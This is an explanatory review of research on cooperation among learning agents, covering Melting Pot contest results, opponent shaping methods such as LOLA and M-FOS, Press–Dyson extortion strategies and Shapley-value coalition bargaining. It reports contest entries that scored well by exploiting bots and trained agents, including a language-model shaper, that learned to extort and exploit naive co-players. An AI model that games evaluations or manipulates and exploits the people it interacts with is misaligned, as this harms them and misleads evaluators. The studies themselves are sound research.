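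The mix of players varies by mode. In visitor mode the bots outnumber the focal agents, and in resident mode the focal agents are the majority. A third mode has no bots and fills every place with copies of a single focal agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The score is the average return of the focal agents, excluding the bots' returns. To make scenarios comparable, Leibo and colleagues rescaled it so that the worst agent they tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. A score of 1 is therefore not a theoretical maximum. The tested agents included "exploiters" trained directly against the bots, but even these did poorly in Clean Up and one form of Commons Harvest because they were too selfish to keep the apples growing.

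The first experiments used 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that learned from the group's average reward. The prosocial agents scored lower overall. In a Stag Hunt game, for example, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as the selfish versions during training but came closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The bots also tended to earn more alongside prosocial agents, but the main score doesn't include the bots' rewards.

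*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. It suggests also measuring the bots' average return, as a sign of how agents might affect people.

### Does a high score show cooperation?

The pot game shows why it matters whether the score includes the bots' payoffs. Suppose one focal agent joins three bots that always contribute. It earns 1 if it contributes and 1.5 if it defects. Defecting therefore scores higher, even though it cuts each bot's payoff from 1 to 0.5. Now suppose three focal agents play with one bot that always defects. They earn 0.5 each if they all contribute and 0 if none do, so cooperating scores higher. To score well in both scenarios, an agent should cooperate with other focal agents and exploit bots that always contribute.

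Entrants in a 2023 public contest used strategies of this sort. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part and that the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. The games were Clean Up, a multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game called Allelopathic Harvest and a territory game.

The winner, a team called Marlshmallows, wrote fixed rules for each game instead of submitting learning agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules. In Clean Up, the team's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only pick apples. One cleaner stops when it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other when it has seen three. The team can therefore leave the cleaning to strangers when they are willing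 to do it.

In the territory game, the same team's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, so a neighbour that does not perform it must be a bot. Later, the agents break through walls to take the bots' territory, and they attack bots that come within reach.

Another entry exploited bots that start cleaning when they see someone else clean. Its agents lined up to recognise one another, got the bots to begin cleaning, and then only ate. In the berry game, a team called rookie planned for its agents to tell each other from strangers by turning blue, an unpopular colour. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed only on the last day, and did badly in that game.

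Tešić and colleagues looked at whether the best entries scored well because they cooperated. They labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it required, and fitted a statistical model to each entry's results. In the model, an entry is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds what the scenario demands. The top entries tended to score well where cooperation was not needed, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger estimated cooperative abilities. These estimates depend on the labels, which the researchers consider incomplete and partly redundant.

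A high score in the contest is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. It shows that an entry responded well to a particular mix of bots, and the best response to many of those bots was to exploit them. Marlshmallows' win on unseen scenarios does show that a team can prepare for strangers, but the rules of the games were known, and the scenarios available during development included similar bots.

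*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a successor contest in 2024 that tested language-model agents in situations described in words.

Language models can also write programs like those of Marlshmallows, as one did for Gathering in Gallego's experiment. That single program controls every player, so it never meets strangers, and a high total return cannot show how it would treat them. Its advantage over a neural network is that people can read its rules. Anyone who reads the winning entry's code, for example, can see when a cleaner will stop cleaning.

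### SocialJax: faster experiments and a check on the games

Melting Pot needs a lot of computing. Training agents for a billion steps in Coins, a simple two-player game, takes about 150 hours with one common software library and 1,300 with another. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote nine environments to run on graphics processors, which cut the Coins training time to under three hours. They report that training is at least 50 times faster across the suite. The speedup comes from running thousands of copies of an environment in parallel. A single copy of the new Clean Up runs at about 1,100 steps a second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies together run at about 610,000.

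The nine environments include Coins, Clean Up, three forms of Commons Harvest and a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or work together to mine gold, which is more valuable. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away. Mushrooms is a version of Externality Mushrooms.

Guo and colleagues trained several standard algorithms in these games and varied the weight agents put on each co-player's reward, relative to their own. The table below gives the returns for different weights. At a weight of 0 agents are selfish, and at 1 they value everyone's reward equally. In the pot game, a weight of one third would be enough to remove the dilemma, because a defector gains 0.5 while three others lose 0.5 each.

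| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Selfish agents did worst in every game and earned nothing in Clean Up. But more sharing did not always help. In Clean Up, agents that valued everyone's reward equally earned little more than half as much as those with a weight of 0.5. When all agents learn from the same total reward, an agent that does nothing is still rewarded for the others' work, and agents can't easily tell which of their own actions helped.

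Guo and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams to check that the games are social dilemmas, using cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. In Clean Up, the motive to defect was greed. At least three agents must clean before apples grow, and once enough do, another agent earns more by eating. Greed was also the main motive in Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma, while fear was the motive in the other six games. In the open form of Commons Harvest, for example, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but a single defector was enough to ruin the harvest for the rest.

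That result is surprising for a commons game, where one would expect an agent among restrained pickers to gain by taking more. The choice of defectors may explain it. They had trained among other selfish agents, in orchards that were soon bare, and had learned to take the last apple in a patch, which kills the patch and hurts the defector too. An agent that took more than its share but left every patch alive might earn more than either type, and the diagram would then show greed. The result for Mushrooms also differs from that of Willis and colleagues, who had earlier found that their version of the game was not a dilemma.

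Returns alone don't show how agents behave, so Guo and colleagues added a measure of cooperation for each game, such as the number of river squares cleaned or the amount of gold mined. In Commons Harvest, they count the apples left on the map. This measure can also mislead, because an agent that never picked an apple would look perfectly cooperative. Guo and colleagues trained some agents with a penalty that disappears only if the co-players earn everything and the agent earns nothing. In the open form of the game, these agents left apples for others to pick, and the return was about 255, compared with 420 for agents that shared a common reward.

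## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: agents that influence each other's learning

Repetition can make cooperation stable between patient players, but agents that learn by policy gradient rarely find it on their own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player earns −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 0 and the other player −3. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable at any discount factor of one half or more, and the experiment used 0.96. Each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which is enough to express tit-for-tat. Even so, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs, almost exactly the −2 that permanent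 mutual defection would give.

Independent learners, which this literature calls naive learners, ignore how their own behaviour affects what a co-player learns. In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses actions for their effect on the co-player's learning. The "opponent" may be a partner.

### Anticipating the co-player's next step

In LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, an agent maximises the return it would get after the co-player's next learning step. The derivation is short if each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the co-player. The players' expected returns, V₁ and V₂, each depend on both parameters.

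1. The agent expects the co-player to take an ordinary policy-gradient step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η sets the size of the step.
2. After that step the agent's return will be V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. The agent changes θ₁ to raise this sum. Its choice of θ₁ affects V₁ directly, and it also affects Δθ₂, because the co-player's best direction depends on how the agent behaves.

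If δ is the size of the agent's own steps, the update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η(∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The first term in the brackets is naive learning. The second, the shaping term, multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy by how much the agent can influence that change. The exact derivative has one more term, for the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂, which Foerster and colleagues dropped to focus on shaping.

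An example shows why this can lead to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4, each act of cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the co-player 3. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability r if the co-player cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. The agent then cooperates in a share rq of the rounds, and if we ignore discounting, the average payoffs are

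V₁ = 1 − rq + 3q and V₂ = 1 − q + 3rq.

A naive agent sees only that reciprocating costs it something (∂V₁/∂r = −q), so it lowers r. Once r is below one third, cooperation no longer pays for the co-player, which lowers q, and both end up defecting. A LOLA agent adds the shaping term. It gains 3 − r for each unit by which q rises, and raising r by one unit raises the co-player's incentive to cooperate by 3. The bracket becomes

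−q + 3η(3 − r).

With q = 0.5, r = 0.2 and η = 0.5, this is −0.5 + 4.2 = 3.7, so the agent reciprocates more. Once r exceeds one third, the co-player starts learning to cooperate out of self-interest. In a single round, the agent could not influence the co-player this way, because the co-player gains 1 by defecting whatever the agent does.

In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and mostly learned tit-for-tat. Agents that had to estimate the gradients from sampled games averaged −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also paired different learning rules, with these average payoffs (the row player's first):

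| | Naive co-player | LOLA co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever learning rule its co-player uses. A more elaborate version, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, brought no further gain. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it earned −1.17 and the ordinary agent earned −1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

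LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, which earns nothing on average. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were of their own colour, but each agent had to read its co-player's network parameters. When the agents instead estimated those parameters from the co-player's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

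### Two LOLA agents misjudge each other

Each LOLA agent updates as if its co-player were a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, in which each agent pushes ahead and expects the other to give way. In some simple games, this drives the agents away from stable outcomes that naive learners would have settled on.

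To fix this, each agent could expect a LOLA co-player. But that co-player should then expect a LOLA agent too, and so on without end, and Willi and colleagues show that the sequence of increasingly sophisticated updates does not always converge. They instead trained two neural networks to output consistent updates, meaning that each is the right response to the other. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents earned nearly the highest possible total, though they did not learn tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent updates can still abandon stable outcomes, so the false assumption that earlier work suspected of causing this failure is not the whole cause.

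### Extortion

A LOLA agent reciprocates to change what its co-player learns, and it need not reciprocate more than that requires. In the example above, if η is only 0.1 and the co-player already cooperates in every round, the bracket is −1 + 0.3(3 − r), which is negative for every r, so the agent reciprocates less. A skilled shaper might therefore return just enough cooperation to keep the co-player cooperating.

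Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, worked out how far a player can take this. They use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Call a player's payoff minus 1 its surplus, since each player gets 1 when both defect. An extortion strategy with factor 3 ensures that the extorter's average surplus is three times its co-player's. It needs to remember only the last round:

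| Last round | Extorter's surplus | Co-player's surplus | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × co-player's | Probability that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extorter's previous move, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or keep falling, so the amounts added must average zero, and so must the fourth column. The extorter's average surplus is therefore three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

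Against a co-player that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, while the victim averages 7 × 3/11, or about 1.91, so their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.73 and 0.91. Both would get 3 from mutual cooperation. Full cooperation is still the victim's best response, because the two surpluses rise and fall together, and a victim that always defects gets 1.

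As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls towards 1, at which point the victim has no reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is one strategy with a factor of 1, which gives both players equal shares.

A naive learner is especially easy to extort. Press and Dyson simulated a player that made small changes to its strategy, each raising its own score, against an extorter with factor 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner moved to full cooperation and ended with 1.59 against the extorter's 3.94, though they did not prove that this always happens. A player who realises that the extorter can also change its strategy can instead refuse to be extorted. Refusing lowers both players' scores, so it helps only if the extorter reacts by asking for less. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this idea with "unbending" strategies, which can bring about fairness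 and cooperation.

People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a program, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and over half of the extorting programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

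### How extorters learn to cooperate

Learning agents can discover extortion on their own. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treated each complete game as one step in a longer game. Its agent, M-FOS, maximised its total reward over 100 such steps while its co-player learned between them, and it needed no formula for how the co-player learns. Against naive learners, M-FOS found an extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson describe, and it also exploited LOLA agents. But two M-FOS agents cooperated if they trained against naive learners first and gradually switched to training together.

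*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, explains this change from exploitation to cooperation. They call an agent learning-aware if it trains on a series of games long enough to show how its co-player learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 2, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started by always defecting. When two of these extorters trained against each other, both became cooperative.

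The factor-3 strategy shows why. If both players use it, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Each then earns 1, the same as if both always defected. But either could raise its payoff to 1.91 by cooperating unconditionally, because the other's strategy rewards cooperation. This explains why both initially move toward cooperation, but the evidence that they reach full cooperation comes from the experiments.

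Cooperation also emerged when learning-aware agents trained in a group that included naive learners, but without them the group never escaped mutual defection. Naive learners are needed because they show that treating a co-player well changes its later behaviour. An agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a co-player cooperates, since this teaches naive learners to cooperate more. Permanent mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium in the mixed group, although it is one in the ordinary repeated game.

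Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain LOLA, whose success depends partly on simulating only a few steps of learning. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real co-player, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents learn to cooperate. With 20 steps, the simulated learner moves far from the real co-player's policy, and both agents learned to extort and earned little. One of these policies did extort a new naive learner, which confirms that the low rewards came from failed extortion rather than plain defection.

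The pattern held for recurrent neural networks, which had to work out from a co-player's behaviour whether it was naive. Agents trained with the new method extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, while the same networks trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting. Meulemans and colleagues also tested agents in a two-player version of Cleanup on a five-by-four grid. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. When playing each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and used the freezing beam less than agents trained by earlier methods.

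### Cooperation from a varied set of co-players

All these methods build in some knowledge of how co-players learn, or rely on a designer to separate fast learners from slow ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can be enough for cooperation if the agents meet varied enough co-players.

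Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of the game so far. They can adapt to a co-player during a game without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Each agent therefore learns quickly within a game and slowly across games, as training updates its weights. Co-players can exploit the fast learning to shape the agent's behavior, and through the slow learning the agent can come to shape theirs.

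Each game lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. Nothing told the agent which kind of co-player it faced. Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks in two ways:

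- **A2C** is a standard policy-gradient method, used here for independent learning.
- **Predictive Policy Improvement** (PPI) trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards the action with the higher predicted return. The network is then trained again on the new games.

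With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. Agents trained only against other learners ended in mutual defection, as did agents that met the full mix of co-players but were told at the start of each game who the co-player was. An agent with this information does not have to adapt during the game, so a co-player has much less opportunity to influence it.

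The second test is more informative because the agents met the same variety of co-players and still defected. Removing the fixed strategies is a less clean test for PPI because it also meant replacing the games on which the network first trained. A2C has no such preliminary training and gave the same result.

Further experiments tested the proposed mechanism in stages:

1. PPI agents trained only against the random fixed strategies. They learned to identify a strategy during the game and switch to the best response.
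2. The researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted.
3. Two extorters from the second stage trained against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated.
4. In the full mix, agents that had not finished training tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later on. If the co-player turned out to be a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

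The evidence is weaker for A2C. Its extorters earned more against the frozen agent, about 1.25 per round compared with about 0.9 for PPI. But when two A2C extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first and then, with some random seeds, fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Cooperation lasted in the full mix, so the fixed strategies may help maintain it as well as start it.

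Weis and colleagues suggest that the result may carry over to large language models, which also learn in context and train on varied data. But their experiments used a much simpler setting, with two small networks choosing between two moves. The games also had a known length, which in theory rules out cooperation. Weis and colleagues expected their networks to be too small for the end of a 100-round game to matter, but larger ones might learn to exploit it. The experiments did not cover groups, where it is harder to reward or punish one member without affecting the rest. However, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a shaping method, Advantage Alignment, that works with more than two agents.

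### When one side is better at shaping

Agents that learn to cooperate in this way do so only with co-players that can influence them, and they exploit the rest. Mutual extortion turns into cooperation because the agents are equally skilled at shaping each other's learning, so the outcome may be very different when one side is better at it.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other updated only after five games and was given a running count of past outcomes, so that it could learn how its play affected the naive learner. The table compares the result with two earlier ones. Each row has its own reference points because the payoffs differ.

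| | Both defect | Weaker side | Stronger side | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA against a naive learner (Foerster and colleagues) | −2 | −1.54 | −1.28 | −1 |
| Factor-3 extortion of a full cooperator (Press and Dyson) | 1 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Language-model shaper against a naive learner (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1 | 0.10 | 3.96 | about 3 |

In the first two rows, the weaker side earns less than it would from mutual cooperation but more than from mutual defection, and it is better off with a shaper than with another naive learner. In the third row, the weaker side would have done far better by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy cannot keep a victim's payoff that low for long if the victim keeps responding to its own payoff. During training, the language-model shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the naive learner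 cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. The payoffs come from games played after training, so they do not show whether the victim would have recovered with more learning.

Extra information alone did not explain the shaper's advantage. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a summary of past play but left its learning schedule unchanged, that learner did not become a successful shaper. A shaper also does not need access to its co-player's internal workings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study and notes that it needs no access to a co-player's learning rule. Keeping an agent's weights secret is therefore not enough to protect it from shaping if it keeps learning from its encounters.

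A better shaper can also help both sides, depending on what it stands to gain. In the Stag Hunt, two naive language models usually settled on hunting hare and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both hunted the stag and earned 3.96. The Stag Hunt has no greed, so the shaper had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper could gain by exploiting a cooperator, and Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained mutual cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most when both cooperated. They left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged, and its average score rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

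## Weighted voting games: learning to form a team and divide the reward

To form a coalition, agents have to choose their partners and agree on how to divide the gain. Political parties face both problems when none of them has a majority.

A weighted voting game is a simple model of forming a team and dividing a reward. Each player has a weight, such as a number of seats in parliament, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. A winning coalition receives a reward of 1 to share among its members, and any other coalition receives nothing.

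### Bargaining power

The characteristic function of a game gives the value v(C) that each coalition C can achieve. In a weighted voting game, v(C) is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. The function does not specify how the members reach an agreement or divide the reward.

Suppose player A has weight 3, players B and C have weight 2 each, and the quota is 5. A can win with B, with C or with both. B and C cannot win without A, because their weights add up to only 4.

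The Shapley value measures how much each player matters. Imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time. The pivotal player is the one whose arrival brings the total weight up to the quota. In a weighted voting game, a player's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which that player is pivotal. Three players can join in six orders:

| Order | Total weight after each arrival | Pivotal player |
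|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 5, 7 | B |
| A, C, B | 3, 5, 7 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 5, 7 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 4, 7 | A |
| C, A, B | 2, 5, 7 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 4, 7 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C are each pivotal in one order, so each has a value of 1/6. A has only three sevenths of the total weight, but no coalition can win without it.

The same idea works when coalitions can have any value. Player i's Shapley value is then

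φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders of the n players, and S is the set of players who join before i.

Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the weights are even more misleading. In a parliament of 100 seats, two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two of them can form a government, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

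Game theorists treat the Shapley value as a fair division because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must get equal shares, and a player who adds nothing to any coalition must get nothing. When two games are combined, each player's share must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

### Fair and stable divisions

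A fair division can give some players a reason to leave. In the game with weights 3, 2 and 2, the Shapley value gives A and B a combined 5/6 of the reward. If they formed a coalition without C, they could split the whole reward so that both get more.

The core is the set of divisions in which every coalition receives at least the value it could achieve alone, so no group has a reason to leave. In this game, A and B must receive 1 between them, which leaves nothing for C, and A and C must also receive 1 between them, which leaves nothing for B, so the only division in the core gives everything to A. B and C can replace each other, so A can always turn to whichever asks for less. Garrido-Merchán works through an equivalent game and describes the Shapley value as what a player contributes on average, and the core as what the player can insist on.

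In the parliament, no division is stable. A stable division would have to give each pair of parties at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every party twice, so the three parties together would need at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to share. If the two large parties agree to take half each, the small party can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4. The party left out can then make a better offer, and so on.

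When the core is empty, some divisions are still less unstable than others. *Neural Payoff Machines* (Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues, 2022) defines the least core as the divisions that minimise the largest gain any group could make by leaving. In the parliament, the least core is an equal split, where any two parties together get 2/3 of the reward and could gain the other 1/3 by excluding the third party.

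### Training agents to negotiate

Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether independent learners would divide rewards as the Shapley value predicts. Each game had five agents and a quota of 15. The researchers drew the agents' weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and excluded games in which all the agents had equal power. They trained the agents for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights, called boards, and tested them on 50 new ones.

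Small differences in weight can produce large differences in power. For one of the paper's example boards, with weights from 5 to 9, the Shapley values work out as follows:

| Weight | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Shapley value | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The agents with weights 7 and 8 have equal power because each can win with the other or with the agent of weight 9. The agent with weight 5 has little power because it needs at least two partners. The core is empty because any four agents can win without the fifth and would gain by taking back any share it had received.

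The agents negotiated under two sets of rules. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a winning team and a division of the reward. If every member of the team accepts, the game ends and each receives the proposed share. If anyone declines, the game continues with a fixed probability to another round with a new proposer. Otherwise it ends and nobody receives anything.

In Team Patches, the agents move around a 15-by-15 grid containing coloured patches. Each agent sets the share it demands for joining a team. The game ends when the agents on one patch have enough weight to win and their demands add up to no more than the reward. Suppose the reward is 7 points. If the agents with weights 7 and 8 stand on one patch and demand 3 and 4 points, they have an agreement. If the agents with weights 6 and 9 stand on another and each demand 4, they have enough weight, but their demands add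 up to 8 points, which is more than the reward. After 100 steps without an agreement, everyone gets zero.

For Propose-Accept, Bachrach and colleagues also wrote two simple bots. One proposed to divide the reward in proportion to the team members' weights, and the other in proportion to their Shapley values. The researchers placed each bot in a group with four learning agents and compared its earnings with those of a learning agent that had the same weight in a group of five learners. On average, the learning agents earned 0.203 of the reward, about 14% more than the weight-proportional bot (0.178) and 10% more than the Shapley bot (0.185). The 0.203 cannot be quite right as an average over all positions, because five agents sharing a reward of 1 earn at most 0.2 each on average.

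These bots were not strong opponents. They picked their teams at random from all the winning ones, even when a smaller team would have let them keep more of the reward. They accepted only half of the offers that exactly matched their target share, but 38% of those that fell short of it by a tenth of the whole reward. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned bots might do better. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the four learning agents trained alongside the bot, which would have let them learn its weaknesses. In another test, the learning agents trained with the weight-proportional bot and then played against the Shapley bot, which earned 0.188, still less than they did.

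### How close the rewards came to the Shapley value

Bachrach and colleagues next compared each agent's average reward with its Shapley value on 20 boards. In the paper's plots, most points lie close to the line where the two are equal under both sets of rules, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The match was worst on boards where power was very unequal. On those boards, strong agents outearned weak ones by less than the Shapley value predicts.

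The match was closer on boards with more similar weights, but this is weak evidence that agents had learned to judge their power, and the unequal boards are a better test. When five agents are nearly interchangeable, almost any rule that treats them alike will give each about a fifth of the reward.

Position also affected the rewards in Team Patches. The researchers varied the heaviest agent's starting point from the edge of a patch to ten squares away, while the others started near a patch. When the heaviest agent started close, it could begin negotiating early and demand a large share. As the distance grew, its average share fell considerably, because the others had time to form a team before it arrived. The Shapley value does not account for starting position, since it depends only on which coalitions can win.

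One possible reason for the mismatch on unequal boards is that the agents could not work out their own bargaining power. Two checks count against this:

1. Bachrach and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict Shapley values from the weights and quota, using correct answers from about 2,400 boards. Although it was smaller than the agents' networks, its predictions on new boards were accurate. Cornelisse and colleagues later obtained low errors even for games with more players than their network had seen in training.
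2. The researchers told the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley values. The agents still deviated from them in the same way.

Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the cause is the learning process, in which every agent maximises its own reward under particular rules while the other agents keep changing. The rules alone can make a large difference, for example in the game with weights 3, 2 and 2. Suppose the players can divide the reward as finely as they like, and another round follows a rejected proposal with probability p. Let a be A's expected share and b the expected share of each of B and C. A player accepts an offer if it is at least the share they expect after rejecting it, which is pa for A and pb for B or C.

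When A proposes, it offers pb to B or C, chosen at random, and keeps 1 − pb. When B or C proposes, it needs A's support and must offer pa. Each player is the proposer a third of the time, so

a = (1 − pb)/3 + 2pa/3.

The players always reach an agreement, so a + 2b = 1, and therefore

a = (2 − p)/(6 − 5p).

The same characteristic function can lead to equal shares, the Shapley value or the core, depending on p, the probability that negotiations continue. If p is 0, A expects only 1/3, because the proposer can take everything and each player is equally likely to propose. If p is 6/7, A expects 2/3, its Shapley value. As p approaches 1, A's share approaches the whole reward, as in the core.

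Bachrach and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for a game with two strong players, three weak players and ten rounds of proposals. Each strong player expects 0.315 of the reward, slightly more than its Shapley value of 0.3, whereas the learning agents shared more equally than the Shapley value predicts. The rules alone might explain the agents' behavior if they expected negotiations to break down easily. It is unclear from these calculations how much of the deviation comes from the rules and how much from imperfect learning.

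### Dividing a gain that depends on the team

In a weighted voting game, all winning coalitions are worth the same, but companies that cooperate usually gain different amounts with different partners. In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained agents for three delivery firms that can save money by serving each other's customers. In one example, the three firms together save 0.88. Firms 1 and 2 save 0.76 without the third, firms 1 and 3 save 0.24, and firms 2 and 3 save 0.01.

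Equal shares would give each firm 0.29, but firms 1 and 2 could leave together and save 0.38 each. The Shapley values are about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.08. Firms 1 and 2 then receive 0.80 between them, more than the 0.76 they could save as a pair, so they have no reason to leave, and neither does any other pair. In this case the fair division is also stable, and it keeps the third firm in the group.

Working out what every coalition could save takes a lot of computation, because each coalition needs a new delivery plan. The agents therefore saw only the locations of the depots and customers and learned to bargain from experience. Mak and colleagues report that the resulting divisions correlated well with the Shapley value and that the method cut computing time by 88%.

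Payments based on the Shapley value can also resolve a social dilemma. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies them to language-model agents and illustrates the idea with a two-player escape game. Without the payments, selfish players do nothing and both earn zero. The payments split the gain from cooperating equally between them.

### Agreements that nobody can break

All agreements in Bachrach and colleagues' experiments are binding. Once a team accepts a division of the reward, the game pays it out, so no agent can promise a partner a share and then keep it. The experiments therefore test how agents choose partners and bargain, but not whether they can trust one another. In the Gifting game, by contrast, agents can betray their allies.

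Binding agreements also don't help players outside the coalition. In a weighted voting game those players receive nothing, and in other settings the coalition can make them worse off than before. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 represent three parties who voted on a plan. If the vote failed, each party received a fixed fallback payoff. In games where the parties' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and every one left one party worse off than the fallback. When the vote had to be unanimous, only 2 of 24 proposals passed, and both benefited everyone.

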